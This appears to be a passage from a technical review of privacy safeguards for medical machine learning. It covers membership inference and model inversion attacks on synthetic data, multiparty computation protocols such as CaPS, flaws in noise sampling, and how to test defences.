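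A hospital with a fixed number of X-rays can't choose the equally accurate model, which would need more patients, so the relevant comparison is with a model trained only on the X-rays it has. Compared with that model, adding generated images nearly doubled the detection rate in the first row, made no difference in the second and lowered it in the last two. It also improved accuracy considerably, from 64.9 to 78.9 per cent on the ten faces. The hospital may find the extra accuracy worth the risk, but it can't rely on artificial X-rays to protect the real ones.

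A dishonest supplier of the generator can make the leak worse. Li and colleagues trained a generator to give all its images of one target class a rare but natural-looking attribute, which widened the gap between generated and real images. In one test on faces, this raised the detection rate from 4 to 26 per cent. The customer would have little reason to suspect the generator, because the classifier was still more accurate than one trained only on the real images.

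All these figures concern membership inference. Inversion is a more basic problem for face recognition, because the synthetic images are meant to show the same people as the real ones. A typical image of a class therefore still shows a real person's face. Synthetic faces avoid this only if they depict people who don't exist, and a model trained on them can't recognise the real people without further training.

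### Health records, genomes and text

Other experiments attack the synthetic dataset or the generator instead of a model trained on the data. A successful attack on the synthetic records shows what information about the real data such a model could learn, but doesn't prove that the model learns it. A failed attack is less informative because a better one may succeed.

Results for health records range from no detectable leak to a substantial one. *An integrated evaluation framework for synthetic clinical data in severely imbalanced settings* describes tests of CTGAN and another neural generator on records for four diseases. The attack found between 4.6 and 5.2 per cent of the training records at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, about the same as guessing. These figures are averages over all records, so they are weak evidence of the risk to unusual patients.

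Attackers did much better in a 2025 contest on synthetic tables made with diffusion models. According to the Vector Institute's *Privacy Potions for Production*, the contest drew more than 700 attack strategies, and the best attack with access to the generator's parameters identified 46 per cent of the training records at a false-positive rate of 10 per cent. That false-positive rate is high for practical use. If an attacker tested 1,000 people who were in the training data and 10,000 who were not, the attack would correctly flag 460 and wrongly flag 1,000.

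Very small groups are harder to protect. *Validated Synthetic Patient Generation for Small Longitudinal Cohorts* (2026) describes a generator for blood-clotting measurements during pregnancy, based on only 23 patients. In each of 40 trials, the researchers built the generator from 15 patients and held back the other 8. Patients used to build the generator were closer to the synthetic records, with a median distance to the nearest record of 10.7, compared with 15.4 for those held back. Making the synthetic records more varied increased the distance, but they then reproduced the relationships between visits less faithfully.

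Genomes carry a further risk because they are distinctive. *Biologically-Informed Hybrid Membership Inference Attacks on Generative Genomic Models* (2025) cites evidence that 30 to 80 common genetic variants can single out one person. The study used language models to generate artificial genetic variants, and attacks were less successful when those models were trained with differential privacy. Smaller models also leaked less on average and were not much less useful.

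In another test, which used real data from CanPath, a large Canadian health study, Reem Al-Saidi of the University of Windsor examined genomes produced by a generator called HAPNEST. Schaessens Coleman (2026), in *Synthetic Doesn't Mean Private*, presents the test as a check on the belief that synthetic health data are safe to share. Marra (2026), in *How Do We Know Synthetic Data Is Protecting Privacy?*, concludes that privacy must be proven, not assumed.

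*The Canary's Echo* (Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who sees only the synthetic text produced by a fine-tuned language model. From that text alone, the attacker could tell with significant success which records the model had been fine-tuned on. A hospital that publishes artificial clinical notes therefore can't rely on keeping the model secret to protect its patients' records.

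### Rare groups

People with unusual records are often both the least protected by training on synthetic data and the worst served by it. A generator that memorises a patient with an unusual condition exposes that patient, but if it ignores the patient, models trained on its data cannot learn the condition.

The Dutch experiment shows how easy the second problem is to miss. Of the 77,495 people in the test data, 13,225 (about 17 per cent) moved house.

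| Model trained on | Movers found | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real records | 2,548 | 83.2 |
| CART | 2,597 | 83.2 |
| CTGAN | 70 | 82.9 |
| CTGAN with differential privacy | 0 | 82.9 |

A hospital that checked only overall accuracy would see a loss of 0.3 percentage points and might approve a model that never predicts the less common outcome. CART did not have this problem, so the problem comes from the particular generators, not from synthetic data in general. Even so, movers are a large group compared with patients with a rare lung disease.

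Differential privacy makes some loss of this kind unavoidable. If only one patient in the data has a disease, a generator that hides whether that patient's record was used must also hide most of what it could have learned about the disease from it. With more noise, the same happens when five or ten patients share a disease. The hospital can reduce the loss by pooling data with other hospitals that have seen similar cases.

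Some methods also shift risk from one person to another. The coreset method in Zhao and Zhang's study favours photographs that a network keeps forgetting during training, because these are the most informative. It selected 74 per cent of the mislabelled canaries, whereas a random choice of the same size would have included about 40 per cent. The people left out gained privacy, but some ordinary photographs that were safe in the full dataset became much easier to detect in the smaller one.

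## Choosing a safeguard for each observer, and using both together

Secure computation and synthetic data protect against different attackers, so a developer rarely has to pick one over the other overall. Choosing is easier when the developer considers each possible attacker separately.

1. Name the observer, such as the company that runs the server or a client who sends queries.
2. Name what this observer must not learn: the training records, the queries or the model's weights.
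3. Find a safeguard in the table that hides it, and check what the same observer can still see.

| Observer | Secure inference under MPC | Secure aggregation | Synthetic data without a guarantee | Synthetic data with differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of the machine that runs the model | Hides queries, and the weights if the owner secret-shares them | No protection | Queries stay visible; weights may reveal less about patients | Queries stay visible; limits what the weights reveal about each patient |
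| Fellow participants in training, or the server that coordinates them | No protection | Hides single updates, but not their sum or the model | Can replace the exchange of updates, but the records may include near-copies | Can replace the exchange of updates; limits what the records reveal about each patient |
| Querying client | Hides the weights, but not the answers | No protection | Answers may reveal less; only tests can tell | Limits what the answers reveal about each patient |
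| Anyone who obtains the weights | Makes theft harder; no protection afterwards | No protection | Weights may reveal less; only tests can tell | Limits what the weights reveal about each patient |
| Recipient of a released dataset | No protection | No protection | Records may include near-copies | Limits what the records reveal about each patient |

A hospital that only wants to stop the cloud company from reading X-rays sent for diagnosis needs secure inference, and synthetic training data would not help. A hospital that plans to publish its model's weights needs synthetic training data instead, because secure inference would not help. The option in the last column gives training records some protection in every row, but only secure inference hides a query.

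### Why one does not replace the other

Pentyala's doctoral dissertation, *Enhancing Privacy in AI* (2025), distinguishes input privacy, which means that nobody sees the data while computers work on them, from output privacy, which means that the result reveals little about any one person.

Suppose three hospitals use MPC to count their patients who have a rare disease and carry the genetic marker. If only one patient has the disease and the count is 1, the result reveals that this patient carries the marker, even if the protocol works perfectly. The hospitals could instead send their records to a trusted curator who adds noise to the count. That protects the result, but the curator sees every record. Pentyala combines the two approaches in "DP-in-MPC", where servers compute the count on shares, add noise while it is still in shares, and then reveal only the noisy count.

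The hospitals could avoid MPC by each making private synthetic data and pooling the results. But the total noise would then grow with the number of hospitals, as it does in federated learning when every participant adds the full amount. Under MPC, the servers add the noise only once.

### CaPS, step by step

Running an entire generator under MPC would be very slow. *Secure Multiparty Computation for Synthetic Data Generation from Distributed Data* (Pereira, Pentyala and colleagues, 2022) shows how to avoid this for a generator that works in rounds. In each round, the generator uses the real records only to choose a statistic to improve and to measure it. Both steps release only noisy results, so everything computed from those results can run outside MPC.

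*CaPS* (Pentyala, Pereira and De Cock, 2024) extended this to better generators, including AIM, which builds synthetic tables from noisy marginals.

1. *Sharing.* Each hospital counts its own patients for every marginal on a public list, splits the counts into secret shares and sends them to the servers.
2. *Adding up.* The servers add the shares, so they hold each combined count without being able to read it. If one institution holds the marker and another the diagnosis, the institutions share the records themselves. The servers then count each combination of values with equality tests on the shares, which takes much longer.
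3. *Selection.* One server holds the current synthetic table and works out its marginals. Together, the servers compare these with the real ones on shares and pick a marginal that the synthetic table reproduces badly. They reveal only which marginal they picked.
4. *Measurement.* The servers add noise to the chosen marginal's counts and reveal the noisy counts.
5. *Generation.* The first server fits a statistical model to all the noisy counts so far and draws a new synthetic table from it. The process then returns to step 3 until the privacy budget or the number of rounds runs out.
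6. *Release.* The first server publishes the last synthetic table.

The selection has to be random, because always taking the worst marginal could reveal whether a particular patient is in the data. The servers choose marginal $q$ with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{\varepsilon'\,\mathrm{err}_q}{2\Delta}\right),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_q$ is the marginal's error, ε′ is the part of the budget set aside for this choice, and Δ is the most that one patient can change the error. With ε′ = 0.2 and Δ = 1, a marginal with an error of 40 is 2.7 times as likely to win as one with an error of 30.

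For the measurement, the servers need noise that none of them knows. They draw twelve random numbers between 0 and 1 as secret shares, add them up and subtract 6. The result has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its distribution is close to a bell curve. They multiply it by σ, the standard deviation the noise needs to have. Each server contributes random bits to every draw, so a draw stays unpredictable as long as at least one server keeps its bits secret.

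Suppose the hospitals have 40, 25 and 15 patients with pneumonia who carry the marker, and σ is 5. The servers hold shares of the total, 80. If the twelve numbers add up to 5.4, the noise is 5 × (5.4 − 6) = −3, and the servers reveal 77. No hospital or server sees the 80 or the −3.

### Accuracy and running time

Pentyala and colleagues compared CaPS with a trusted curator who runs the same generator on the pooled records. They used three small public datasets, split each between two data holders, and set ε to 1. They trained classifiers on the synthetic records and tested them on real ones. The table gives the results for AIM with logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

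| Dataset | Measure | Trusted curator | CaPS, each holder has different people | CaPS, each holder has different columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer recurrence, 285 records | AUC | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| | Seconds | 98 | 100 | 99 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS), 7,214 records | AUC | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| | Seconds | 153 | 156 | 301 |
| Diabetes, 768 records | AUC | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| | Seconds | 97 | 114 | 97 |

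On the two larger datasets, hiding the records from the curator reduced accuracy little or not at all, as expected, since the servers carry out the same calculation. The breast cancer data can't show whether hiding the records affects accuracy, because every classifier, including the curator's, was close to chance. The choice of generator mattered more than the use of MPC. On the diabetes data, a simpler generator, MWEM+PGM, reached an AUC of only 0.62 with a trusted curator.

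Most of the running time went into fitting the statistical model, which needs no encryption. These times come from a simulation on one machine, so they exclude network delay. In a separate test on a fast local network, three semi-honest servers took 2.9 seconds to count the marginals of a table the size of the diabetes dataset, with divided columns, and about 1.2 seconds for each round of AIM. Protection against a malicious server raised the counting time to 22 seconds. Two semi-honest servers took 135 seconds and exchanged 30 gigabytes. These figures exclude the preparatory phase, which matters most for two servers.

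### Preparing and tuning the data under MPC

CaPS starts from tables whose columns already have a few fixed categories. Real measurements need sorting into ranges first, and a developer usually tries several settings before publishing anything. *End to End Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation* (Pentyala, Sitaraman and colleagues, 2024) moves both the sorting and the trial of settings into the protocol.

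The test data held the activity of 958 genes in 1,181 patients with leukaemia or other conditions. For each gene, the servers sort the patients' secret-shared values, find the three cut-off points that divide them into quarters, and replace each value with the number of its quarter. Setting the cut-off points from the pooled data worked better than letting two hospitals each set their own. A decision tree trained on the synthetic data differed in accuracy from one trained on real data by 35 percentage points with separate cut-offs and 8 points with joint ones. For logistic regression, the difference fell from 2.6 points to 0.3.

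To tune the generator, the servers produce a candidate dataset, train a classifier on it and test the classifier on held-out real records, all on secret shares. Each hospital also submits a minimum score as secret shares. The servers publish synthetic data only if the classifier's score meets every hospital's minimum, and they never reveal that score. In a test with three semi-honest servers, the MPC parts took about 2.5 hours. This time excludes generating the synthetic data, a part of the tuning loop that the test ran outside MPC.

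Pentyala and colleagues count the privacy budget only once, arguing that the failed candidates stay secret. This understates the privacy loss, because tuning on real records also uses up budget. Choosing among only four settings could not reveal much, but the stated ε does not cover that choice. The cut-off points did not satisfy differential privacy either.

Filienko, De Cock and Pentyala (2026), in *Federated Generation of Synthetic RNA-seq Data*, made the approach much faster by processing all patients for a gene at once rather than one by one. Their generator measures a fixed list of marginals and so needs no selection step. On 4,323 samples from ten types of cancer tissue, classifiers trained on the synthetic data identified the tissue with 95.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 95.8 per cent for a trusted curator, though at ε = 10, which is a weak guarantee. Their counting step also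 outperformed a 2025 design by Fu and others by 28 and 32 per cent on the two largest tests.

Generating this dataset took about 7 minutes with semi-honest servers and almost 6 hours with protection against a malicious one. All the servers ran on a single machine, so these times leave out network delay between servers. The protocol needs about 263,000 rounds of messages, which would add more than two and a half hours if each round took 35 milliseconds, the one-way delay on the long-distance link described earlier. The servers should therefore be close together, though different organisations must still run them.

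The method's privacy guarantee also has a gap, because the servers publish the exact average of each quarter, without noise, to turn quarters back into gene activity. If a quarter contains four patients and has an average of 5, an attacker who knows that three of the values are 4, 5 and 5 can work out that the fourth is 6. Real quarters contain hundreds of patients, but differential privacy is supposed to hold even against an attacker who knows every other patient's data. Filienko and colleagues acknowledge the problem, which they inherited from the original version for a single data owner. On average, membership attacks on their synthetic data did little better than guessing.

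### Noise that gives itself away

The noise itself may have a more serious flaw. In *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy*, Fu and Wang (2026) examined systems that draw standard noise on shares and then multiply it by σ. They list six as vulnerable, including CaPS.

The problem arises because the servers can represent only numbers on a fixed grid. Suppose the grid contains only whole numbers and σ is 3. The standard noise is then a whole number, so multiplying it by σ always gives a multiple of 3. The servers reveal a noisy count of 83, and an attacker knows that the true count is 80 if a certain patient is in the data and 79 if not. A count of 80 requires noise of 3, which is possible, but 79 requires noise of 4, which is impossible. The attacker can therefore infer that the patient is in the data, whatever ε the developers calculated. Real systems use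 a much finer grid, but multiplication still leaves gaps in it.

Fu and Wang attacked two of the six systems, one for statistics and one for federated learning. When σ was 2 or more, they could tell nearly every time which of two datasets had produced the output. In the federated learning test, guessing from the size of the noise alone was right only 61 per cent of the time at the highest noise level. More noise made the attack easier because it widened the gaps. Neither system's released code included the noise generator, so Fu and Wang rebuilt both generators from the published descriptions. They did not attack CaPS. Filienko and colleagues reuse the CaPS method, including the multiplication, so their system has the same weakness in theory.

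The proposed repair draws noise directly on the fine grid. The servers toss one biased coin on shares for each binary digit of the noise, with biases chosen so that the digits together follow the right distribution. This makes every point on the grid possible. The coins are independent, so the servers can toss them all at once, which saves many rounds of messages. Over a simulated long-distance link, the new method ran up to 1,300 times faster than a flawed one, but the flawed method computed logarithms and other difficult functions on shares. CaPS's twelve random numbers take much less computation, so the repair would make CaPS correct but not necessarily faster.

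The hospitals could also add noise to their own counts before sharing them, as in secure aggregation, but each would have to add extra in case the others collude and subtract the noise they added. In a test with 16 participants who trained a model on handwritten digits, Fu and Wang found that guarding against 15 dishonest participants in this way made the model unusable at every finite ε they tried. Generating the noise inside the protocol avoids the need for this extra noise.

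### Three hospitals and one diagnostic model

The hospital in the running example and its two partners want to train a model on all their patients and offer it to clinics through a cloud company. Because CaPS produces tables and the X-rays are images, the hospitals have radiologists record each X-ray as a few findings, such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart. Each patient becomes one row with these findings, an age group, the marker and the diagnosis. Clinics later send the same kind of row as a query.

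| Design | Cloud company | Partner hospitals | Insurer with an account | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning, ordinary hosting | Reads queries and holds the weights | See updates and weights | Gets the model's answers | Little beyond ordinary training |
| Secure aggregation, then secure inference | Sees only shares | See sums of updates and the weights | Gets the same answers | An independent second server, and slower answers |
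| Pooled synthetic data without a guarantee, ordinary hosting | Reads queries; weights leak an unknown amount | See synthetic records that leak an unknown amount | Gets answers that leak an unknown amount | Some accuracy, and testing for leaks |
| Joint private synthesis, ordinary hosting | Reads queries; ε limits what the weights reveal | See noisy counts and synthetic records, limited by ε | Gets answers limited by ε | Accuracy lost to noise, and a one-off MPC run |
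| Joint private synthesis, then secure inference | Sees shares of queries; ε limits what the weights reveal | The same as in the previous row | The same as in the previous row | Both of the costs above |

Only the last design protects both the patients in the training data and the patients whom clinics ask about. The joint synthesis should need fairly little computation, because each hospital counts its own patients and the servers only have to add the counts, choose marginals and draw noise. Pereira and colleagues describe an option in which the three hospitals run the three servers themselves. With replicated sharing, however, any two hospitals could combine their shares and read the third one's counts. A hospital that does not trust the other two to refrain from this needs an outside server, or a slower protocol that stays secure even if every other party colludes.

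Using both safeguards also makes secure inference faster. If the hospitals train the model only on private synthetic data with a small ε, they can let the cloud servers see the weights, as the fastest systems do, and keep only the queries in shares. They may still want to hide the weights for commercial reasons. A model whose input is a row of findings also needs far fewer operations than the image classifiers that take seconds per X-ray.

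The insurer can still learn something in every design. In the earlier example, it raised its estimate that a patient carries the marker from 30 to 66 per cent. If all of that increase comes from patterns in other patients' records, joint synthesis does not remove it. The guarantee limits only what the patient's own record can add. If ε is 1 for replacing a record, that record can multiply the odds by at most 2.7, which would raise the estimate from 66 to 84 per cent. In practice it would probably add much less. Federated learning with secure aggregation alone sets no such limit.

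These figures depend on the software generating its noise correctly and on nobody publishing exact averages alongside the synthetic table. Before using CaPS or its successors, the hospitals should replace the noise generator and take the precautions described earlier for choosing ranges, tuning the synthetic data generator and checking rare diseases.

If the model has to read the X-ray images directly, CaPS does not help. The hospitals can instead train on the images with secure aggregation, add enough noise to their updates for differential privacy, and host the model under secure inference. This protects against the same observers as the previous design, but the hospitals get no synthetic dataset to share with researchers.

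### When something simpler works better

A hospital that owns all its training data and needs a single model should usually train it on the real records with DP-SGD. This approach also did better than synthetic data in Zhao and Zhang's image experiments. If the hospital trains on its own machines, MPC adds nothing to training because the hospital already holds every record.

Several hospitals that want one simple model can skip synthetic data too. Pentyala's dissertation describes a protocol for logistic regression in which servers combine the hospitals' secret-shared records, scale every row to a limited length and train the model on the shares. The servers then add noise to the trained weights before revealing them. Synthetic data are more useful when the hospitals have not yet decided which models they want, or when many researchers need to inspect and label the records.

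Secure inference is unnecessary if the clinic can run the model on its own computer. The hospital can send the clinic the weights, provided that it trained them with a meaningful privacy guarantee and is willing to give the model away. The patient's data then never leave the clinic.

If the main worry is what the insurer can infer from general medical patterns, the hospital can test whether the model needs the marker. If the model does not take the marker as an input, the insurer cannot compare its answers for carriers and non-carriers. The hospital can also refuse accounts to insurers.

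For a disease with only a handful of known patients, even pooled data may be too scarce to remain useful once noise is added. Filienko and colleagues mention an older option, the controlled data enclave, in which approved researchers analyse real records inside a restricted system. The enclave requires trust in the operator and the researchers, and any result they take out can still reveal something about a patient.

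## Testing whether a deployed model resists inversion

Many of the safeguards described so far do not guarantee a limit on what an attacker can recover, so the hospital can judge them only by attacking its own model. Safeguards with a mathematical guarantee need testing too, because the software may not meet the proof's assumptions. A sound test has five steps.

1. *Fix the attacker.* Write down what the attacker can access and what they already know.
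2. *Compute the baseline.* Work out how often the attacker would succeed without the model.
3. *Run several attacks.* Choose attacks that exploit different kinds of leak.
4. *Report the most exposed records.* Give their results separately from the average.
5. *Adapt the attack.* Change it to suit the defence, then run it again.

### What the attacker knows

The hospital should test the model separately against each observer. Testing with access to the weights makes sense even if the hospital secret-shares them, because they could leak later.

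The result also depends on how many attributes of a person the attacker already knows, and which ones. Golob and colleagues attacked synthetic versions of a US census table. Knowing six attributes instead of three raised the score of one attack by about 15 points out of 100, but knowing ten added only 3 more. With six attributes, an attacker who knew about people's jobs and working hours did better than one who knew only demographic facts. On a diabetes survey, the demographic facts were more useful. A tester who tries only one set of known attributes may underestimate the risk.

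### What the attacker could guess anyway

Suppose 5 of 100 patients carry the genetic marker. An attacker who always guesses "non-carrier" is right 95 per cent of the time, so an attack with 95 per cent accuracy may have extracted nothing from the model. Golob and colleagues correct for this by weighting each person by the rarity of their true value. Each carrier counts as 100/5 = 20 and each non-carrier as about 100/95 = 1.05, so both groups have a total weight of 100. Always guessing "non-carrier" then scores 50 out of 100.

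As a second baseline, the tester holds back some randomly chosen patients before training and runs the same attack on them, to show whether the attack exploits a person's own record. The table shows this comparison for an attack that infers from a released table whether a person's income is high or low, a task on which guessing scores 50.

| Released table | People in the data | People held back | Difference |
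|---|---|---|---|
| Real records with risky cells removed | 92.8 | 72.8 | 20.0 |
| TabDDPM, a diffusion model | 86.4 | 72.9 | 13.5 |
| Synthpop, a statistical generator | 73.7 | 72.1 | 1.6 |
| MST with ε = 1 | 54.9 | 54.7 | 0.2 |

Synthpop and TabDDPM equally expose people outside the training data, because attackers can make inferences about them from population-level patterns. Only TabDDPM exposes people in its training data much more than people outside it. The hospital needs the figures for both groups, since a correct guess can harm a patient whether or not the model memorised their record.

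The baseline should also include the model's accuracy, because a model that has learned little has little to leak. Smith and colleagues tested RoLSS, a defence that removes one of the network's shortcut connections. On photographs of celebrities, their strongest attack succeeded 7 per cent of the time against the defended model and 70 per cent against an undefended one. But the defended model recognised only 54 per cent of new photographs, compared with 85 per cent for the undefended model. On photographs of actors, where the defended model kept 89 per cent accuracy, the attack succeeded 63 per cent of the time. Testers should therefore compare defences at similar accuracy.

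Testers should also include DP-SGD in the comparison. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) re-examined five defences that have no mathematical guarantee. None could compete with DP-SGD tuned for high accuracy, even though that tuning left DP-SGD without a meaningful guarantee too.

### Several attacks and the most exposed people

In the same five case studies, earlier evaluations had underestimated leakage by a factor of about ten. Aerni and colleagues blame weak attacks and a failure to examine the most vulnerable records.

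Different attacks expose different people. Golob and colleagues ranked 10,000 training records by their risk under two attacks on TabDDPM's output. One looked for a close match among the synthetic records, and the other tried to reconstruct hidden attributes. The rankings placed 3,269 people above the median risk for one attack and below it for the other. Two unrelated rankings would split roughly 5,000 people this way, so the agreement was fairly weak. The matching attack tended to find ordinary people whose records the generator had nearly copied, while the reconstruction attack found unusual people without a close copy.

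TabDDPM exposed the most unusual tenth of people 3.4 times as much as the rest, and American Indians and Alaska Natives seven times as much as white people. An average hides these differences, but *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (Steier, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the synthetic-data vendor Gretel.ai, describes a privacy grade that averages the results of many simulated attacks. A hospital should ask for results by patient group and for the most exposed records.

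Measuring a low false-positive rate requires many people whose data was held back from training. If an attack wrongly flags none of 200 such people, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent. Measuring a rate of 0.1 per cent takes several thousand people.

### Judging a reconstructed face

Researchers usually score image reconstruction with a second classifier, trained on the same private photographs as the target model. If it recognises the intended person, the attack counts as a success. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, show that this method can greatly exaggerate how much the target model leaks. They ran the Plug & Play attack on a ResNet-152 model trained on photographs of actors. The usual classifier accepted 87 per cent of the reconstructions. Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model, compared each reconstruction with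 four real photographs and accepted only 30 per cent.

The two classifiers learned the same task from the same photographs, so a meaningless pattern that misleads one often misleads the other. To test this explanation, Ho and colleagues collected reconstructions, produced by a similar attack, that did not resemble the target. The usual classifier still accepted 89 per cent of them, but less than 1 per cent of ordinary photographs of strangers.

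The score for an attack that used a generator trained on faces in artworks fell from 72.5 to 1.6 per cent. This casts doubt on the earlier finding that such a generator is enough for a successful attack.

Gemini also makes mistakes when judging matches. On real photographs, it recognised 94 per cent of true matches and wrongly accepted 4 per cent of false ones, but it may be stricter with imperfect reconstructions.

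The usual classifier can also underestimate a leak. Smith and colleagues replaced it with one they had trained to ignore tiny changes to pixels, which makes it rely more on visible features. The measured success rate then fell from 82 to 46 per cent for an undefended model. For a model that had itself been trained to ignore such changes, the rate rose from 43 to 90 per cent on the same images.

A tester should use at least two judges, check each on real photographs, and have people look at a sample of the reconstructions. For chest X-rays, where the classes are diseases, the judges also have to compare each reconstruction with individual patients' scans.

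### A defence that misled the attack

Some defences change how the model is trained in order to hinder inversion. In *Confidently Wrong*, Zhang and colleagues examined three of them.

- *BiDO* trains the network so that its internal values depend less on the input image and more on the label.
- *Random erasing*, in a version called MIDRE, blanks out part of each training image, so the model never sees the whole face at once.
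- *Negative label smoothing* sets the target for the correct name slightly above 1 and the targets for all other names slightly below 0, which pushes the model towards extreme confidence.

The table gives results for ResNet-152 on photographs of actors, scored by the usual kind of classifier. It includes Mixup, a standard training technique explained below. "Confidence on strangers" is the average probability the model assigns to its top prediction for faces of people who were not in its training data.

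| Training | Accuracy (%) | Successful attacks (%) | Confidence on strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.39 | 85.93 | 0.42 |
| BiDO | 92.54 | 49.40 | 0.60 |
| Random erasing | 90.60 | 23.33 | 0.88 |
| Negative label smoothing | 92.21 | 16.00 | 0.90 |
| Mixup | 94.64 | 10.93 | 0.27 |

All three defences made the model more confident about strangers. An ordinary model becomes more confident in the target's name as the attacker's reconstruction approaches the target. A defended model may be almost certain that a face is the target's even when it looks nothing like the target. The attack can then barely raise the model's confidence any further, so it stops far from the target.

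Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by dividing the model's raw scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. For example, raw scores of 20 and 10 give the first name a probability of 0.99995. Dividing both scores by 10 lowers that probability to 0.73. The order of the names stays the same, so the model's predictions do not change.

Raising the temperature from 4 to 35 increased the attack's success rate against a defended model from 29 to 84 per cent, which shows that the model still contained the private information. Anyone with the weights can rescale the scores in the same way, so the defence offers little protection against someone who steals the weights and knows the defence was used.

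The opposite change, sharpening an undefended model's outputs, made the model look safer by lowering the attack's success rate from 90 to 56 per cent, again without changing any prediction.

Overconfidence only partly explains why the defences worked. An extended version of BiDO lowered the model's confidence on strangers to 0.22, but the attack still succeeded only 52 per cent of the time, about as often as against the original BiDO.

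Overconfidence also makes a model less reliable. Suppose a face recognition system rejects anyone whose top score is below a threshold, set so that it accepts 95 per cent of known people. It would also accept 19 per cent of strangers with ordinary training, and 98 per cent with negative label smoothing. A diagnostic model with the same fault could assign almost complete confidence to its diagnosis of a patient whose disease was absent from its training data.

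### Mixup and the limits of a good result

Mixup trains the model on blends of two images. If a blend is 70 per cent one person and 30 per cent another, the model learns to give the two names probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. In Zhang and colleagues' test, this reduced the attack's success rate from 85.93 to 10.93 per cent and lowered accuracy by only 1.75 percentage points. Softening the labels without blending the images gave no protection. Mixup had the lowest attack success rate in seven of eight combinations of dataset, network and attack.

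However, Zhang and colleagues ran both of their attacks only with the standard settings. Smith and colleagues also tested Mixup, on photographs of actors, and found that adapting their attack raised its success rate from 49 to 91 per cent. They used a milder form of Mixup, in which one image usually dominates the blend, so their result does not refute the 10.93 per cent figure, but it does mean that a hospital should not rely on that figure without testing the stronger form against an adapted attack.

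### Adapting the attack

In adapting the Plug & Play attack, Smith and colleagues made its steps ten times larger and tried two other loss functions. One of them applies the idea of negative label smoothing to the attack itself. Let $p$ be the model's probability for the target's name, $o$ the raw score behind it and $C$ the number of names. The slope that guides the attack is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o} = p - \left(1 - \alpha + \frac{\alpha}{C}\right).$$

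With α = 0, this loss is ordinary cross-entropy. When the model is almost certain ($p$ = 0.999), the slope is only −0.001, so the attack barely moves. Smith and colleagues set α to −0.05, which makes the slope about −0.051 at the same point and keeps the attack moving.

The table shows success rates in per cent against ResNet-152 models trained on photographs of actors. The last column gives the best result among the standard attack and two adapted versions.

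| Defence | How it works | Standard attack | Best of three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDO | Weakens the link between input and internal values | 75.4 | 87.6 |
| Random erasing | Hides part of each training image | 45.6 | 70.4 |
| Trap-MID | Plants a pattern that lures the attack away from real faces | 40.1 | 87.3 |
| TL-DMI | Trains only the later layers on private data | 15.1 | 45.9 |
| Negative label smoothing | Makes the model overconfident | 10.5 | 69.2 |

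The paper that proposed negative label smoothing tested a higher learning rate and a cross-entropy loss, but only separately. Smith and colleagues found the defence's weakness by changing both together. A tester should therefore vary several settings at once and put at least as much effort into attacking each defended model as the undefended one.

### Privacy against robustness

In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, Torp (2026) argues that some models resist inversion because they rely on patterns that people cannot see, not because they depend less on their training data. These patterns help to classify new photographs, but they don't help an attacker draw a recognisable face. Tiny changes to the pixels can also disrupt them.

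To test the idea, Torp trained models to rely on such patterns. In Smith and colleagues' tests on photographs of actors, the best of the three attacks succeeded against such a model only 6 per cent of the time. But Zhang and colleagues found that changing each pixel by at most 0.05 per cent of the brightness range reduced the accuracy of a model trained this way to zero, while an ordinary model was still 85 per cent accurate. A diagnostic model trained this way could misread an X-ray after a change that no doctor would notice.

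Smith and colleagues found that the trade-off extends to other defences. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's leakage from its ordinary accuracy and its accuracy after tiny changes to the pixels, then tested it on 32 models with defences or training methods that they had not used to fit it. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, the formula scored 0.60 with the standard attack and judge, and 0.74 with the adapted attacks and the judge that relies on visible features. Some defences had seemed to escape the trade-off mainly because the standard test understated their leakage.

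Given this trade-off, if a defence appears to stop inversion while the model stays accurate and robust, the attack may have failed for some other reason. The trade-off is only a statistical pattern in face recognition, though, so the hospital cannot use it to calculate a safe level of robustness for chest X-rays. Smith and colleagues leave open whether a practical defence can avoid it.

### Distance scores for synthetic data

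Vendors often cite the distance to the closest record as evidence of privacy. *ReMIA* (2026) describes a common test that measures the share of training records closer to a synthetic record than to any held-back real one. A share well above 50 per cent suggests a leak. According to *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), half of the leading vendors rely only on distance scores and other measures of resemblance.

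In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) show that such scores can miss many vulnerable records. They tested nine combinations of generator and dataset, and in seven of them every synthetic dataset passed the distance tests. Membership attacks still worked on many of the unusual records. When they attacked all 1,000 training records for one combination, the attack's AUC was at least 0.8 for 54 records, where 0.5 is guessing.

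Only one person in the census data had "Holland-Netherlands" as country of origin. Generators trained with this person's record produced the value in 92 per cent of their synthetic datasets, and generators trained without it never did. Anyone who saw the value could tell that the person was in the training data. All the datasets still passed the distance test, because the synthetic records with that value differed from the real one in other columns, and the distance score gives every column equal weight.

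*Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) reports that distance scores correlate strongly with the results of machine-learning attacks that see only the synthetic data, and explains that such attacks tend to give similar records similar values. Yao and colleagues, by contrast, found no meaningful correlation with the membership attacks they used. The two findings are compatible if distance scores detect leaks that come from close resemblance but miss others. A bad score is thus a reason to reject a dataset, but a good score doesn't show that the dataset is safe.

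*SMOTE and Mirrors* (2025) calls distance an inadequate measure of privacy for data made with SMOTE, which adds artificial records to a rare class by blending real ones. The paper's membership attack scored an AUC above 0.9 on all but one dataset, and every record its reconstruction attack returned was real.

The scores can also leak information, since computing them requires the real records. If the hospital generated its synthetic data with differential privacy and then published exact distance scores, the ε for that data would not account for leakage from the scores.

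### Canaries before synthesis

To test synthetic data, the hospital should add canaries to the real records before it fits the generator. Canaries added afterwards would test only the diagnostic model and miss anything the generator memorised.

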